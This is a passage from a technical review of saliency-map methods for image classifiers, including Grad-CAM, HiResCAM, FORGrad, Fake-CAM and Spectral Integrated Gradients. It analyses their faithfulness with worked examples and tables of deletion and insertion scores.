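The weights are 0.2 for map 1 and −0.2 for map 2. The left cell gets 0.2 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and the right cell gets −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because cells with negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. They found that the maps located objects less well without this step.

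### Where the smoothness comes from

A 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map can represent at most 3.5 cycles across the image, because a wave needs at least two values per cycle. Upsampling the map to 224 by 224 pixels adds no information, though bilinear interpolation leaves slight bends at the grid points that add weak higher frequencies. A map that scores every pixel separately can represent up to 112 cycles and has 50,176 values, compared with 49 for Grad-CAM. The speckle of the raw gradient therefore cannot appear in a Grad-CAM map, whatever the network computes.

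Enlarging the grid also assumes that each cell's activation comes from the patch of image beneath it. In ResNet-50, this patch is 32 by 32 pixels. But convolutions widen the area that affects a cell, and by the last layer this area is more than 400 pixels across, larger than the image. Pixels near the centre of the area usually have the most influence, so the assumption is often reasonable, but Grad-CAM includes no check of it.

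The averaging of gradients smooths the map in a second way. Each feature map gets one weight for all its cells, so the map cannot show that the network uses the same feature differently in different places. This step defines a surrogate. Grad-CAM treats the layers after the feature maps as if they computed

T = Σ_k α_k Σ_ij A^k_ij,

a function that adds up each feature map without regard to position. The derivative of T is α_k in every cell. Because α_k is an average, T has the gradient closest to the network's own, in squared distance, among all surrogates that ignore position in this way.

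### What the averaging loses

Suppose one feature map has activations (1, 1) and gradients (+1, −0.8). The average gradient is 0.1, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a score of +0.1. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives +1 and −0.8. If the rest of the network is linear with no constant term, the class score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Setting the second activation to zero would raise the class score to 1, yet Grad-CAM marks both cells as equally strong evidence for the class.

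In this example, the Grad-CAM values still add up to the right total, 0.2. With activations of (2, 0), they do not. The class score is then 2, but the Grad-CAM values are 0.2 and 0. Before negative values are dropped, the general relation for one feature map is

Σ g_ij A_ij = Z(ḡĀ + cov(g, A)),

where g_ij is the gradient in a cell, bars denote averages over the cells, and cov is the covariance, which is positive if the feature tends to be active where the gradient is high. Grad-CAM keeps the first term, ZḡĀ, and loses the covariance.

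Draelos and Carin (2020) built an alternative on this point in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for Faithful Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

H = Σ_k g^k ⊙ A^k,

where ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. They proved that HiResCAM highlights only places that raised the class score if the network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. The argument is short. Such a network computes

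S_c = b + Σ_k Σ_ij w^k_ij A^k_ij,

so the gradient in each cell is the weight w^k_ij, and each product is exactly what that activation adds to the score. The values of H add up to S_c − b.

If the network has more layers with ReLUs after the feature maps, the score is still linear within each small region, so the products still add up to the score minus a constant. But removing a whole cell may move the feature maps into another region, where the gradients are different. HiResCAM then predicts the effect of large changes poorly, as the raw gradient does.

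Draelos and Carin also tested Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, partly with crowdsourced evaluations. Grad-CAM often highlighted larger, smoother areas than HiResCAM, including places the network had not used. A larger area may cover more of an animal and so look more convincing, which is the danger Jacovi and Goldberg saw in plausible but unfaithful explanations.

For many common classifiers, however, the two methods agree. ResNets average each feature map over all positions and pass the averages to one linear layer:

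S_c = b + Σ_k w_k (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij.

The gradient is w_k/Z in every cell of feature map k, so averaging it changes nothing. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the older class activation mapping (CAM), which uses the weights w_k directly, therefore give the same map up to a constant factor, apart from the dropped negative values. The surrogate T is then the network's final stage without the constant b. Draelos and Carin's objection therefore applies to networks that treat positions differently after the last convolution, such as the VGG family with its fully connected layers, and to Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers.

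### Maps that see through walls

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested for this failure in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a VGG-like classifier that could not use the lower part of the image, so any positive score there is a mistake. Most tests of faithfulness have no known right answer to check against.

Most of the CAM-based methods tested, including Grad-CAM, gave positive scores to the hidden part of the image. The researchers measured this effect on two new datasets, in which each image has one subject above another. They also analysed Grad-CAM mathematically on a simple masked network with random initial weights and found the same behaviour, so it can arise without training.

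The two-cell example shows how this can happen. Suppose the upper and lower cells both have an activation of 1, but the later layers ignore the lower cell. The gradients are (1, 0), their average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives both cells 0.5. The lower cell gets a positive score because the filter responds to the subject there and the upper cell's gradient makes the filter's weight positive. HiResCAM would give (1, 0), because the gradient at the lower cell is zero.

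Here Grad-CAM discards information about which positions the network uses. The map is unfaithful at every perturbation scale, because no change to the hidden part of the image, small or large, affects the score. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues deliberately built their network so that it couldn't use that part. Their experiment shows that Grad-CAM can make this error, but doesn't measure how often it does so in ordinary classifiers. In a ResNet with average pooling, positions don't differ in this way, so Grad-CAM's averaging loses no such information.

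### Tests with scrambled parameters

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) provided the best-known evidence in Grad-CAM's favour in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their parameter-randomisation test assumes that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps after each replacement. They compared the new maps with the originals by eye, rank correlation and image similarity.

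Raw gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights. Guided Backpropagation failed. At each ReLU, it blocks the derivative if the unit is inactive, as ordinary backpropagation does, but also if the derivative is negative. Its maps have crisp outlines that look much more like the photographed object than a raw gradient does. Those outlines stayed almost the same after the researchers scrambled the higher layers, so they could not have revealed much about how the network chose its label.

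Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation to restore fine detail, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. In their study, crowd workers asked which of two objects a map explained were right 61 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guided Grad-CAM also failed the randomisation test. Grad-CAM made the combined map specific to a label, but the map's sharp lines still came from Guided Backpropagation, which barely responds to the higher layers.

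A Grad-CAM map can pass the test and still be wrong. In the example with activations (1, 1) and gradients (+1, −0.8), suppose scrambling the later layers changes the gradients to (−1, 0.3). The weight changes from 0.1 to −0.35, and the map changes from 0.1 in both cells to zero in both. Grad-CAM passes because its map changed with the parameters, although the original map was wrong about the second cell. A map can also pass while highlighting parts of the image that the network cannot use.

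### Grad-CAM under certification

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM with eleven other methods on five ImageNet classifiers. They computed each method's map for 100 noisy copies of an image and marked the top K per cent of pixels in each copy. A pixel is certified if it is marked in more than 75 per cent of the copies, or unmarked in more than 75 per cent. Certification guarantees, with high confidence, that the pixel's status stays the same for every image within a distance of 0.10 from the original.

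This guarantee covers only small changes to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a total distance of 0.10 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by about 0.00026, roughly a fifteenth of one brightness level. The guarantee applies to the smoothed map of marked pixels, not to the original Grad-CAM map.

Anani and colleagues applied every method at two places in the network, the input and the last layer with a spatial grid. Grad-CAM did badly at the input because the "feature maps" there are the red, green and blue channels. Averaging the gradient over each channel leaves only three weights and discards almost all the raw gradient's information about position. The resulting map is a recoloured copy of the photograph with its negative values removed. The smoothness of an ordinary Grad-CAM map is harmless only to the extent that the deep feature maps already separate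 the object from its surroundings.

To test faithfulness, Anani and colleagues deleted the certified top pixels in steps, starting with the most important, and tracked the classifier's confidence. On ResNet-18, Grad-CAM at the input caused the smallest drop of all the methods. But a method can score poorly on this test for lack of robustness as well as lack of faithfulness, because the test deletes only certified pixels. Few of Grad-CAM's pixels were certified at the input, so there may have been little to delete.

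At the last layer, most methods changed the prediction after one deletion step. Grad-CAM located the right object best in composites of four images from different classes, except on a vision transformer. Each object filled a quarter of the composite, which is large enough for a coarse map to resolve.

The behavior of the raw gradient at the last layer is a reason to distrust the deletion result. Average pooling makes this gradient the same in every cell, and the ResNet-18 maps were nearly constant, although Anani and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling. The maps had very high certification rates because they hardly changed, but they located objects no better than chance. Deleting their top pixels nevertheless also made the classifier's confidence fall steeply. The researchers suspect that the grid-like pattern of deleted pixels disrupted the classifier without identifying relevant regions.

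### Three comparisons with random deletion

If Grad-CAM finds the pixels that matter, deleting pixels in the order it ranks them should lower the class probability faster than deleting them at random. Three studies from 2026 made this comparison, and each got a different result.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) used semiconductor wafer maps, which are 64-by-64-pixel images showing which chips on a wafer are faulty. The classifiers assigned each wafer to one of nine defect patterns, such as a central cluster or a ring at the edge. The researchers deleted pixels by setting them to zero, the background value. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) used photographs of hand signs, and *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) used photographs of diseased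 and healthy crops. These two studies replaced deleted pixels with a blurred version of the image.

| Images and network | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, random | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| Wafers, DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| Hand signs, small network | 0.081 | 0.211 | 0.888 | 0.605 |
| Crops, small network | 0.34–0.36 | 0.225 | 0.93 | 0.902 |

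(The figures for crops cover both Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, which scored almost alike.)

On the wafers, Grad-CAM's deletion scores were about the same as those of a random ordering. The scores come from 198 images and one training run per network. They vary so much between images that each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so ResNet18's advantage of 0.012 is too small to distinguish from noise. On the hand signs, Grad-CAM clearly beat the random ordering at both deletion and insertion. On the crops, it was worse than random at deletion and slightly better at insertion.

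The Grad-CAM maps looked smooth and plausible when laid over the wafer images. Viewed alone, ResNet18's map was nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine defect patterns. The maps from both ResNet18 and DenseNet121 had almost no correlation with the positions of the faulty chips. When Jia and colleagues rotated or shifted the images or added noise to them, DenseNet121's maps stayed very stable, with a median similarity of about 0.99, because they hardly depended on the image.

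Some of the maps were blank because the weighted sum of feature maps had almost no positive values, so setting the negative ones to zero left nothing to rank. Jia and colleagues tried removing this step in pilot checks, but the comparison between networks changed little.

### What separates the three results

The wafer classifiers did rely on particular pixels. When Jia and colleagues ranked pixels with RISE instead, the deletion scores fell to 0.091 for ResNet18 and 0.130 for DenseNet121. RISE has an advantage here because it works much like the deletion test, masking parts of the image and recording the probability. Even so, these scores rule out the possibility that the evidence was spread too evenly for any ranking to beat a random one.

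The size of the grid is a more likely cause. Standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shrink each side of the image 32-fold, which leaves a 2 by 2 grid for a 64-pixel wafer image. A map with four values can carry only one cycle across the image, so it can highlight one quarter of the wafer but cannot outline a ring or isolate a cluster at the centre, where all four cells meet. Jia and colleagues confirm the 2 by 2 grid only for a third network, the Swin transformer, but the blobs confined to one quarter of the wafer fit the same grid in ResNet18 and DenseNet121. For the hand signs, Grad-CAM had a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels.

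The size of the input area that affects each cell may matter more than the coarse grid, which does not explain why the blob stayed in the same corner. In a standard ResNet18, a window of 435 by 435 pixels can affect a cell in the last layer, so any of the four cells, including the upper left one, could respond to a defect anywhere on the wafer. Grad-CAM would then correctly identify the cell that accounted for the score, but enlarging the map would wrongly place the evidence in that cell's corner.

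Draelos and Carin identified a real fault in gradient averaging, but the difference between these results seems to have other causes. Grad-CAM failed on a standard ResNet18, which ends with average pooling, so averaging the gradients loses nothing. It succeeded on the hand-sign network, which combines the average and the maximum of each feature map and passes them through several further layers. The gradients in that network can differ between cells, so averaging them can lose information.

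Another experiment by Jia and colleagues is consistent with the idea that the grid matters. On 256-pixel photographs of manufactured objects, where the standard grid is 8 by 8, Grad-CAM's deletion score for ResNet18 was 0.413, compared with 0.886 for RISE. But these networks also differed in being pretrained on ImageNet and in having to detect any defect rather than name its pattern. The experiment included no random ordering for comparison, and RISE did so badly that beating it is only weak evidence for Grad-CAM.

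The difference between the hand-sign and crop results needs another explanation, because the two studies share two authors, a similar small network and the same testing procedure. Both networks use Swish, a smooth activation function, so the one case where Grad-CAM clearly beat random deletion did not involve a ReLU network. Randomising the parameters of the last stage and the classifier made the maps nearly uniform in both studies, so the parameter-randomisation test did not predict which maps would do well at deletion.

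Mandal and colleagues attribute their result to how the evidence is distributed in the image. A hand fills a small part of the picture and the shape of its fingers determines the hand sign, whereas a leaf fills most of the frame and symptoms of disease may be spread across it. Removing the brightest region of the map leaves much of the diseased tissue visible, so the model keeps its prediction. That region may still be sufficient for the prediction, which is closer to what insertion measures, but the insertion test could show little about this because even a random order scored 0.902.

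The random ordering itself may be partly responsible. When removed pixels are replaced with blurred ones, Grad-CAM's order blurs one large connected patch after another, while a random order scatters single blurred pixels among sharp ones across the image, which resembles adding noise. In a separate test, the crop classifier's accuracy at the strongest of five levels was 64 per cent with blur but only 20 per cent with noise. Scattered deletions could therefore lower the probability quickly even if none of the pixels were especially important.

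The choice of replacement also affected the wafer scores. When Jia and colleagues used blur instead of zeros, ResNet18's deletion score rose from 0.486 to 0.559 and DenseNet121's from 0.544 to 0.681. ResNet18 moved from third to first among the study's four networks, although neither the networks nor the maps had changed.

Some of the hand-sign evidence suggests that a sharper map can be less faithful. Grad-CAM++, which gives each cell its own weight when it averages the gradients, produced compact maps that stayed close to the fingers. It scored worse than Grad-CAM on both deletion (0.110 against 0.081) and insertion (0.774 against 0.888). Ahmed and Syfullah concluded that the network used the whole hand and that the broader maps described this better. They also multiplied the images by the maps, which lowered the network's confidence by 54 per cent with Grad-CAM and 97 per cent with Grad-CAM++.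 This comparison is weaker support, because a broader mask leaves more of the image visible regardless of which parts the network uses. The deletion and insertion scores do not have this bias, because they use only the map's ranking of pixels.

A fairer control would delete random patches of the same size and shape as Grad-CAM's, for example by using the map of a different image. If Grad-CAM still did worse on the crops, the cause would be the map or the spread of the evidence, not the difference between deleting patches and deleting scattered pixels. None of the three studies included such a control or varied the grid size while keeping the network and images the same.

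## FORGrad: filtering out high frequencies and scoring better

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) removed the high spatial frequencies from gradients, a procedure they call FORGrad. Most of the methods that use gradients then scored higher on tests of faithfulness, which suggests that smoothing a saliency map does not always make it less faithful.

Muzellec and colleagues first compared the frequency spectra of saliency maps from two kinds of methods. "White-box" methods, such as the raw gradient and SmoothGrad, need the network's gradients, while "black-box" methods, such as RISE, need only its outputs. Over 1,000 images, white-box maps had more power at high frequencies than black-box maps, and they generally scored lower on faithfulness. The team suspected that the high frequencies in the gradient caused the lower scores.

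### The filter and its surrogate

FORGrad takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, sets every component above a cut-off frequency to zero, and transforms the result back. SmoothGrad or any other white-box method then uses the filtered gradient in place of the raw one. For row B from the first section (7, 5, 7, 5, 3, 1, 3, 1), removing the fastest wave, which has four cycles, gives 6, 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2. Lowering the cut-off to one cycle gives 5.0, 6.4, 6.4, 5.0, 3.0, 1.6, 1.6, 3.0, which also blurs the edge in the middle.

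The filtered gradient has an explicit surrogate. Write P for the filter, x for the image and S for the class score, and let

S_P(z) = S(x + P(z − x)).

This function blurs every change to the image before the network sees it. By the chain rule, its gradient at x is P∇S(x), the filtered gradient. For any change d to the image,

d · P∇S(x) = (Pd) · ∇S(x),

because P is symmetric. The filtered map therefore predicts the response to d by applying the raw gradient to a blurred version of d.

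If the change d is already smooth, filtering leaves it unchanged (Pd = d), so the raw and filtered gradients make the same prediction, however large d is. If d consists only of fine detail, the filtered gradient predicts no response. Filtering can therefore improve predictions only when d contains fine detail and the raw gradient wrongly predicts the response to that detail, which never happens for infinitesimal changes.

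The order of filtering and taking absolute values matters, as it does when averaging over noisy copies. Suppose a row of derivatives is +3, −3, +3, −3, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the filter averages neighbouring pairs. Filtering first gives 0 on the left and 1 on the right, while taking absolute values first gives 3 and 1, which reverses the ranking. Muzellec and colleagues got better scores by filtering the gradient than by filtering the finished map (0.37 against 0.32 for SmoothGrad). Averaging over noisy copies and filtering are both linear, so their order alone can't explain the difference, but a nonlinear step such as taking absolute values could.

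### Choosing the cut-off

Muzellec and colleagues measured faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. For each combination of network and method, they computed this score at a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet images and kept the cut-off with the highest average. They then reported results on 1,280 other images. The best cut-off varied across networks and methods.

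Their scale for the cut-off runs from 224, which removes nothing, down to 0. For the gradient multiplied by the image on ResNet50, the best value was 10, while the map at 5 was too diffuse to read. (A row of 224 pixels holds at most 112 cycles, so the numbers probably count each frequency together with its mirror image.)

The table gives the scores for ResNet50. Muzellec and colleagues replaced the missing pixels with zeros in the main experiment and with random noise in a second experiment.

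| Method | Zeros: before | Zeros: after | Noise: before | Noise: after | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Gradient × image | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 41 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 48 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 41 |
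| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – | 0.30 | – | 5 |
| Sobol (black-box) | 0.34 | – | 0.33 | – | 578 |
| RISE (black-box) | 0.41 | – | 0.34 | – | 626 |

(The paper prints 0.35 for the filtered gradient × image with noise, but its own insertion and deletion scores, 0.33 and 0.11, give 0.22.)

With zeros, filtered SmoothGrad beat every black-box method except RISE and ran more than seven times as fast as any of them. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad already scored 0.36 without a filter and gained nothing from one. With noise, SmoothGrad's gain from filtering shrank from 0.14 to 0.03, and Sobol and RISE were well ahead of it again. The raw gradient gained about the same amount in both experiments.

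The other two networks were a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, which is convolutional. Both normally use the smooth activation GELU, so only ResNet50 is a ReLU network. On ConvNeXt, filtering raised the raw gradient's score from −0.01 to 0.06 but lowered Integrated Gradients' score from 0.11 to 0.07. On the transformer, SmoothGrad's score rose from 0.11 to 0.17, and most other methods' scores changed little.

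Filtering also made most maps more robust to noise in the image. This is largely guaranteed because a low-pass filter never makes a vector longer. Two filtered gradients therefore can't be further apart than the raw ones. Later steps, such as multiplying by the image, can undo the benefit. On ResNet50, Integrated Gradients became slightly less robust.

### Whether the selection favours the filter

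Computing the final scores on separate images guards against a cut-off that did well by chance, and choosing only one cut-off per network and method leaves little room for overfitting. But any peculiarity of the score affects both sets of images. The range of cut-offs also includes no filtering, so the selected filter can't score lower than the unfiltered method on the images used to choose it. Some improvement was therefore almost certain, and only its size is informative.

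If a cut-off separated noise from information, it should also be the best one on other tests of faithfulness. Muzellec and colleagues tried μFidelity, which sets random groups of pixels to a constant and correlates the drop in the network's output with the groups' total saliency. The best cut-offs for μFidelity often differed from those for insertion minus deletion. With the cut-offs chosen for insertion minus deletion, filtering hardly changed μFidelity, which went from 0.40 to 0.39 for the raw gradient and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad.

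Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in μFidelity. They made random maps, some with one soft blob and others with the blob's pixels scattered over the image. Neither kind contains information about the network, but the scattered maps had a μFidelity of 0.31 and the blobs only 0.14. On insertion minus deletion, the scattered maps scored 0.04 and the blobs −0.02, which the researchers take as evidence that their main score has no such bias.

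This control rules out the simplest objection to FORGrad, that any smooth map would score well. Scattered maps even scored slightly better, because scattered deletions lowered the class probability faster (0.138 against 0.205). But a randomly placed blob often misses the object. Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, so a centred blob in every image would be a harder control to beat.

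*Learn to Rank* (2026) goes much further than FORGrad in optimizing for the test, since it trains an attribution method directly on a differentiable version of deletion and insertion. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that black-box methods may score well because their procedures resemble the tests, as masking regions one at a time resembles deletion. Tuning a filter to improve the score gives white-box methods a milder form of the same advantage. A fairer comparison would also tune SmoothGrad's noise level and RISE's mask size to improve their scores.

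### Pooling and strides

Muzellec and colleagues trace the high frequencies mainly to max-pooling. Suppose a layer pools the activations 3, 1, 2, 5, 4, 0, 1, 6 in pairs, and the derivative with respect to each of the four outputs is 1. Max-pooling sends each derivative to the larger member of its pair, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Average pooling splits each derivative evenly, which gives 0.5 everywhere.

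A stride greater than one, which makes a filter skip positions as it moves, can have a similar effect. If a filter with weights 1, 1, 1 moves two cells at a time, one window covers every other cell and two windows cover the cells in between. When the derivative at every output is 1, the gradient therefore alternates between 1 and 2. In two dimensions, the pattern resembles a checkerboard.

In ResNet50, high-frequency power in the gradient jumped at the layers between blocks where the grid shrinks. An untrained network had much the same profile, so the jumps probably come from the architecture rather than anything the network learned. They became smaller when Muzellec and colleagues replaced both max-pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling, so this control doesn't show how much each contributed. A standard ResNet50 has only one max-pooling layer, near the input, and otherwise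 shrinks its grids with strided convolutions.

The experiments on VGG16 isolate pooling better, because that network's convolutions don't skip positions. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the high-frequency power. Keeping max-pooling but moving its window one cell at a time also reduced it, while increasing the step from two cells to four made little difference. Max-pooling therefore contributes to the high frequencies, but much of its effect depends on moving the window more than one cell at a time.

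They attribute the smaller gains on the vision transformer to its lack of pooling and striding, but it does have a strided step. It cuts the image into patches and applies the same linear map to each one, which is a convolution with a stride as wide as a patch. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) describes grid-like patterns in transformer gradients that come from this step and from the attention layers. It suppresses them by averaging over small shifts and rotations of the image, and then averages over noise as SmoothGrad does.

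### When an exact derivative is an artefact

A derivative that max-pooling sends to one cell is still the exact derivative of the network's function. Muzellec and colleagues call the high frequencies "artifacts" and describe FORGrad as a repair, but these frequencies can be artifacts only in the sense that they are irrelevant at the perturbation scale of interest.

In a max-pooling window with activations 5.00 and 4.99, the gradient is (1, 0). If the second activation rises by 0.5, the output rises by 0.49, but the gradient predicts no change. A smoothed gradient of (0.5, 0.5) predicts a rise of 0.25, which is closer. If the activations are instead 5 and 0, the gradient is again (1, 0), but the same rise in the second activation leaves the output unchanged, as the raw gradient predicts, while the smoothed gradient wrongly predicts a rise of 0.25. Because the raw gradient is the same in both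 cases, a filter applied only to the gradient can't distinguish them.

Striding, by contrast, is a linear operation. If cells alternate between being covered by one window and by two, the resulting difference in the layer's sensitivity holds for changes of any size. Filtering out the checkerboard then removes accurate information about that layer, much as smoothing did for the linear classifier with weights 1, 0, 1, 0. Wróbel and colleagues likewise accept that the grid patterns in transformers contribute to the model's behaviour, but remove them because they are nearly the same for every image and so do little to explain an individual prediction.

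Muzellec and colleagues supported their claim by testing how well a filtered gradient predicts the network's output at x + ε, adding the change it predicts for the step ε to f(x). The error was close to that of the unfiltered gradient and much lower than with a gradient of zeros or shuffled values. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative. But the strength of this test depends on the pattern of ε. If ε brightens every pixel equally, the formula implies that filtering doesn't change the prediction at any cut-off, even in a network that relies heavily on fine texture. A step made of fine texture would be a more demanding test.

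### Needed pixels and sufficient pixels

Almost all of FORGrad's gain came from insertion, at least in the experiment with noise, for which Muzellec and colleagues report insertion and deletion scores separately. Filtering raised the raw gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09. Deletion scores got worse for five of the seven white-box methods, stayed the same for SmoothGrad, and improved only for Integrated Gradients.

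Insertion measures whether the top-ranked pixels are enough for the network to recognise the class, while deletion measures whether the network needs them. Filtering gathers scattered bright pixels into patches. A network trained on photographs may recognise a restored patch of fur more easily than the same number of separate pixels, even if the patch was not what mattered most in the full image. The filtered maps were better at identifying a recognisable part of the object, but no better at identifying the pixels the network needed.

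Both tests also feed the network images unlike those it was trained on. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) consider this the basic weakness of such tests, since convolutional networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces pixels with those from a heavily blurred copy of the image, so that the test images stay closer to natural photographs. But Petsiuk and colleagues pointed out that a classifier can often infer what a blurred region shows.

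The replacement value affects the ranking of methods even for a linear classifier, where unfamiliar images are not a problem. Let S = 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.9. Replacing a pixel with black (0) lowers the score by 1.0 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second. Replacing it with grey (0.4) lowers the score by 0.2 and 0.5. The gradient, (2, 1), describes the classifier completely, but ranking the pixels by gradient puts the first one ahead, which matches the score drops for black but not for grey.

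*Back to the Baseline* (2025) found the same problem in practice. It compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and replacements that included noise, constant values, local averages and images with only part of their frequency spectrum. The methods' ranking by deletion score depended strongly on the replacement, and the same was true for vision transformers.

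The order of removal also matters, and not only for ROAR. Mumuni and Mumuni report that most tests without retraining rank methods inconsistently depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first. A map that marks a few crucial pixels correctly and ranks the rest at random scores well when the most relevant pixels are removed first and badly when the least relevant are. FORGrad's deletion scores cover only removal starting with the most relevant pixels.

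### Fake-CAM

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) introduces a deliberately useless method, Fake-CAM, to expose flaws in two other popular scores, Average Drop and Average Increase. Fake-CAM's map is 1 everywhere except the top left corner, where it is 0. Both scores are computed by multiplying the image by the map and running the network on the result. Average Drop is the average percentage by which the class probability falls, counting any rise as zero. Average Increase is the percentage of images for which the probability rises.

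| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.4 | 47.5 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 33.0 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 48.5 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 46.0 | 13.3 | 54.2 |

Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks in the study because it leaves the image almost untouched. Its Average Increase was close to 50 per cent, as expected if hiding a corner raises or lowers the probability more or less by chance. That still beat every real method on four of the six networks.

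Fake-CAM had the worst deletion score on every network. On insertion, it beat some real methods, including Grad-CAM, but only on VGG-16. Mumuni and Mumuni's claim that Fake-CAM can outperform leading methods "on existing metrics" is therefore too broad. Fake-CAM is strong evidence against Average Drop and Average Increase, but only weak evidence against the score that FORGrad uses. Its insertion and deletion scores also mean little, because nearly all its pixels are tied and the order of removal depends on how the software breaks ties.

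Poppi and colleagues proposed combining Average Drop with two other measures. One is the total brightness of the map, which penalises maps that highlight everything. The other checks whether a method gives the same map after the image is multiplied by the first map. Fake-CAM scores almost zero on the combination. However, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports that other naive maps can do well on both Average Drop and total brightness. Penalising large maps may also be wrong, since a network that uses the whole object needs a large map to describe it.

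### Spectral Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which appears in the table above, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, usually a black image, to the real image. At each step, it multiplies each pixel's derivative by the change in that pixel. The values in the map add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the real image and the baseline. The standard path is a straight line, so from a black baseline, every pixel brightens in proportion to its final value.

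Other paths give the same total but divide it differently among the pixels. For S = x₁x₂, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each pixel 0.5. Raising the first pixel to 1 and then the second gives the first pixel 0 and the second 1, because the first pixel has no effect while the second is black. Each map exactly describes how the output changed along its own path.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, chose a path that introduces the main structure of the image before its details. They treat each colour channel of the difference between image and baseline as a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which splits it into simple patterns with weights σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . As the path runs from 0 to 1, pattern i starts to appear at

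sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω. With their setting of ω = 0.4, the largest pattern fades in between 0 and 0.4, one with half its weight between 0.3 and 0.7, and the smallest between about 0.6 and 1. The patterns are not waves, and Kim and colleagues stress that the decomposition orders them by energy, not frequency. In natural photographs, the two orders roughly agree.

Unlike FORGrad, this method discards nothing, because the path ends at the complete image and the map's values still add up to the full change in output. It also explains a very large perturbation, from a black image to a photograph, instead of a small one. Kim and colleagues tested it on three datasets and three networks, again using insertion minus deletion, and it scored best in seven of the nine combinations. On ImageNet with ResNet18, it scored 0.342, against 0.159 for standard Integrated Gradients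 and 0.312 for a path that gradually sharpens a blurred image.

The method also did well on tests other than insertion and deletion. Kim and colleagues used the test of Rong and colleagues, which hides the shape of the removed area, and the method scored best on all three networks when they combined both orders of removal. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, the sharpening path scored slightly better on two of the three. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, removing half of the pixels reduced accuracy to about 30 per cent, the lowest of any method compared.

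However, much of the advantage over the standard method depends on the baseline. In a test on 500 images, starting from a blurred copy of the image instead of a black image raised standard Integrated Gradients to 0.304, while the spectral version scored 0.314. The choice of output also mattered. Kim and colleagues explain the class probability, and explaining the class score instead lowered their method's results by 0.13 on average.

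They also built the path from other decompositions, including the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into waves much as the Fourier transform does. Averaged over the nine combinations, this path scored 0.273, compared with 0.405 for singular value decomposition. Standard Integrated Gradients averages 0.288 in their main results, so introducing waves from coarse to fine did not improve on a straight path. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from patterns adapted to each image, not from the coarse-to-fine order alone. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the cosine path, which used the same settings as their own method.

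## Expected frequency and the explanation gap: one measure across methods

Deletion, insertion and infidelity scores all depend on how the tester chooses to change the image. In their work on the trade-off between complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues looked for a measure that didn't depend on this choice. They reduce a saliency map's spatial spectrum to one number, its expected frequency (EF). They use the EF to measure the map's complexity, and its distance from the raw gradient's EF to measure the map's unfaithfulness.

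### Expected frequency

The definition is

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

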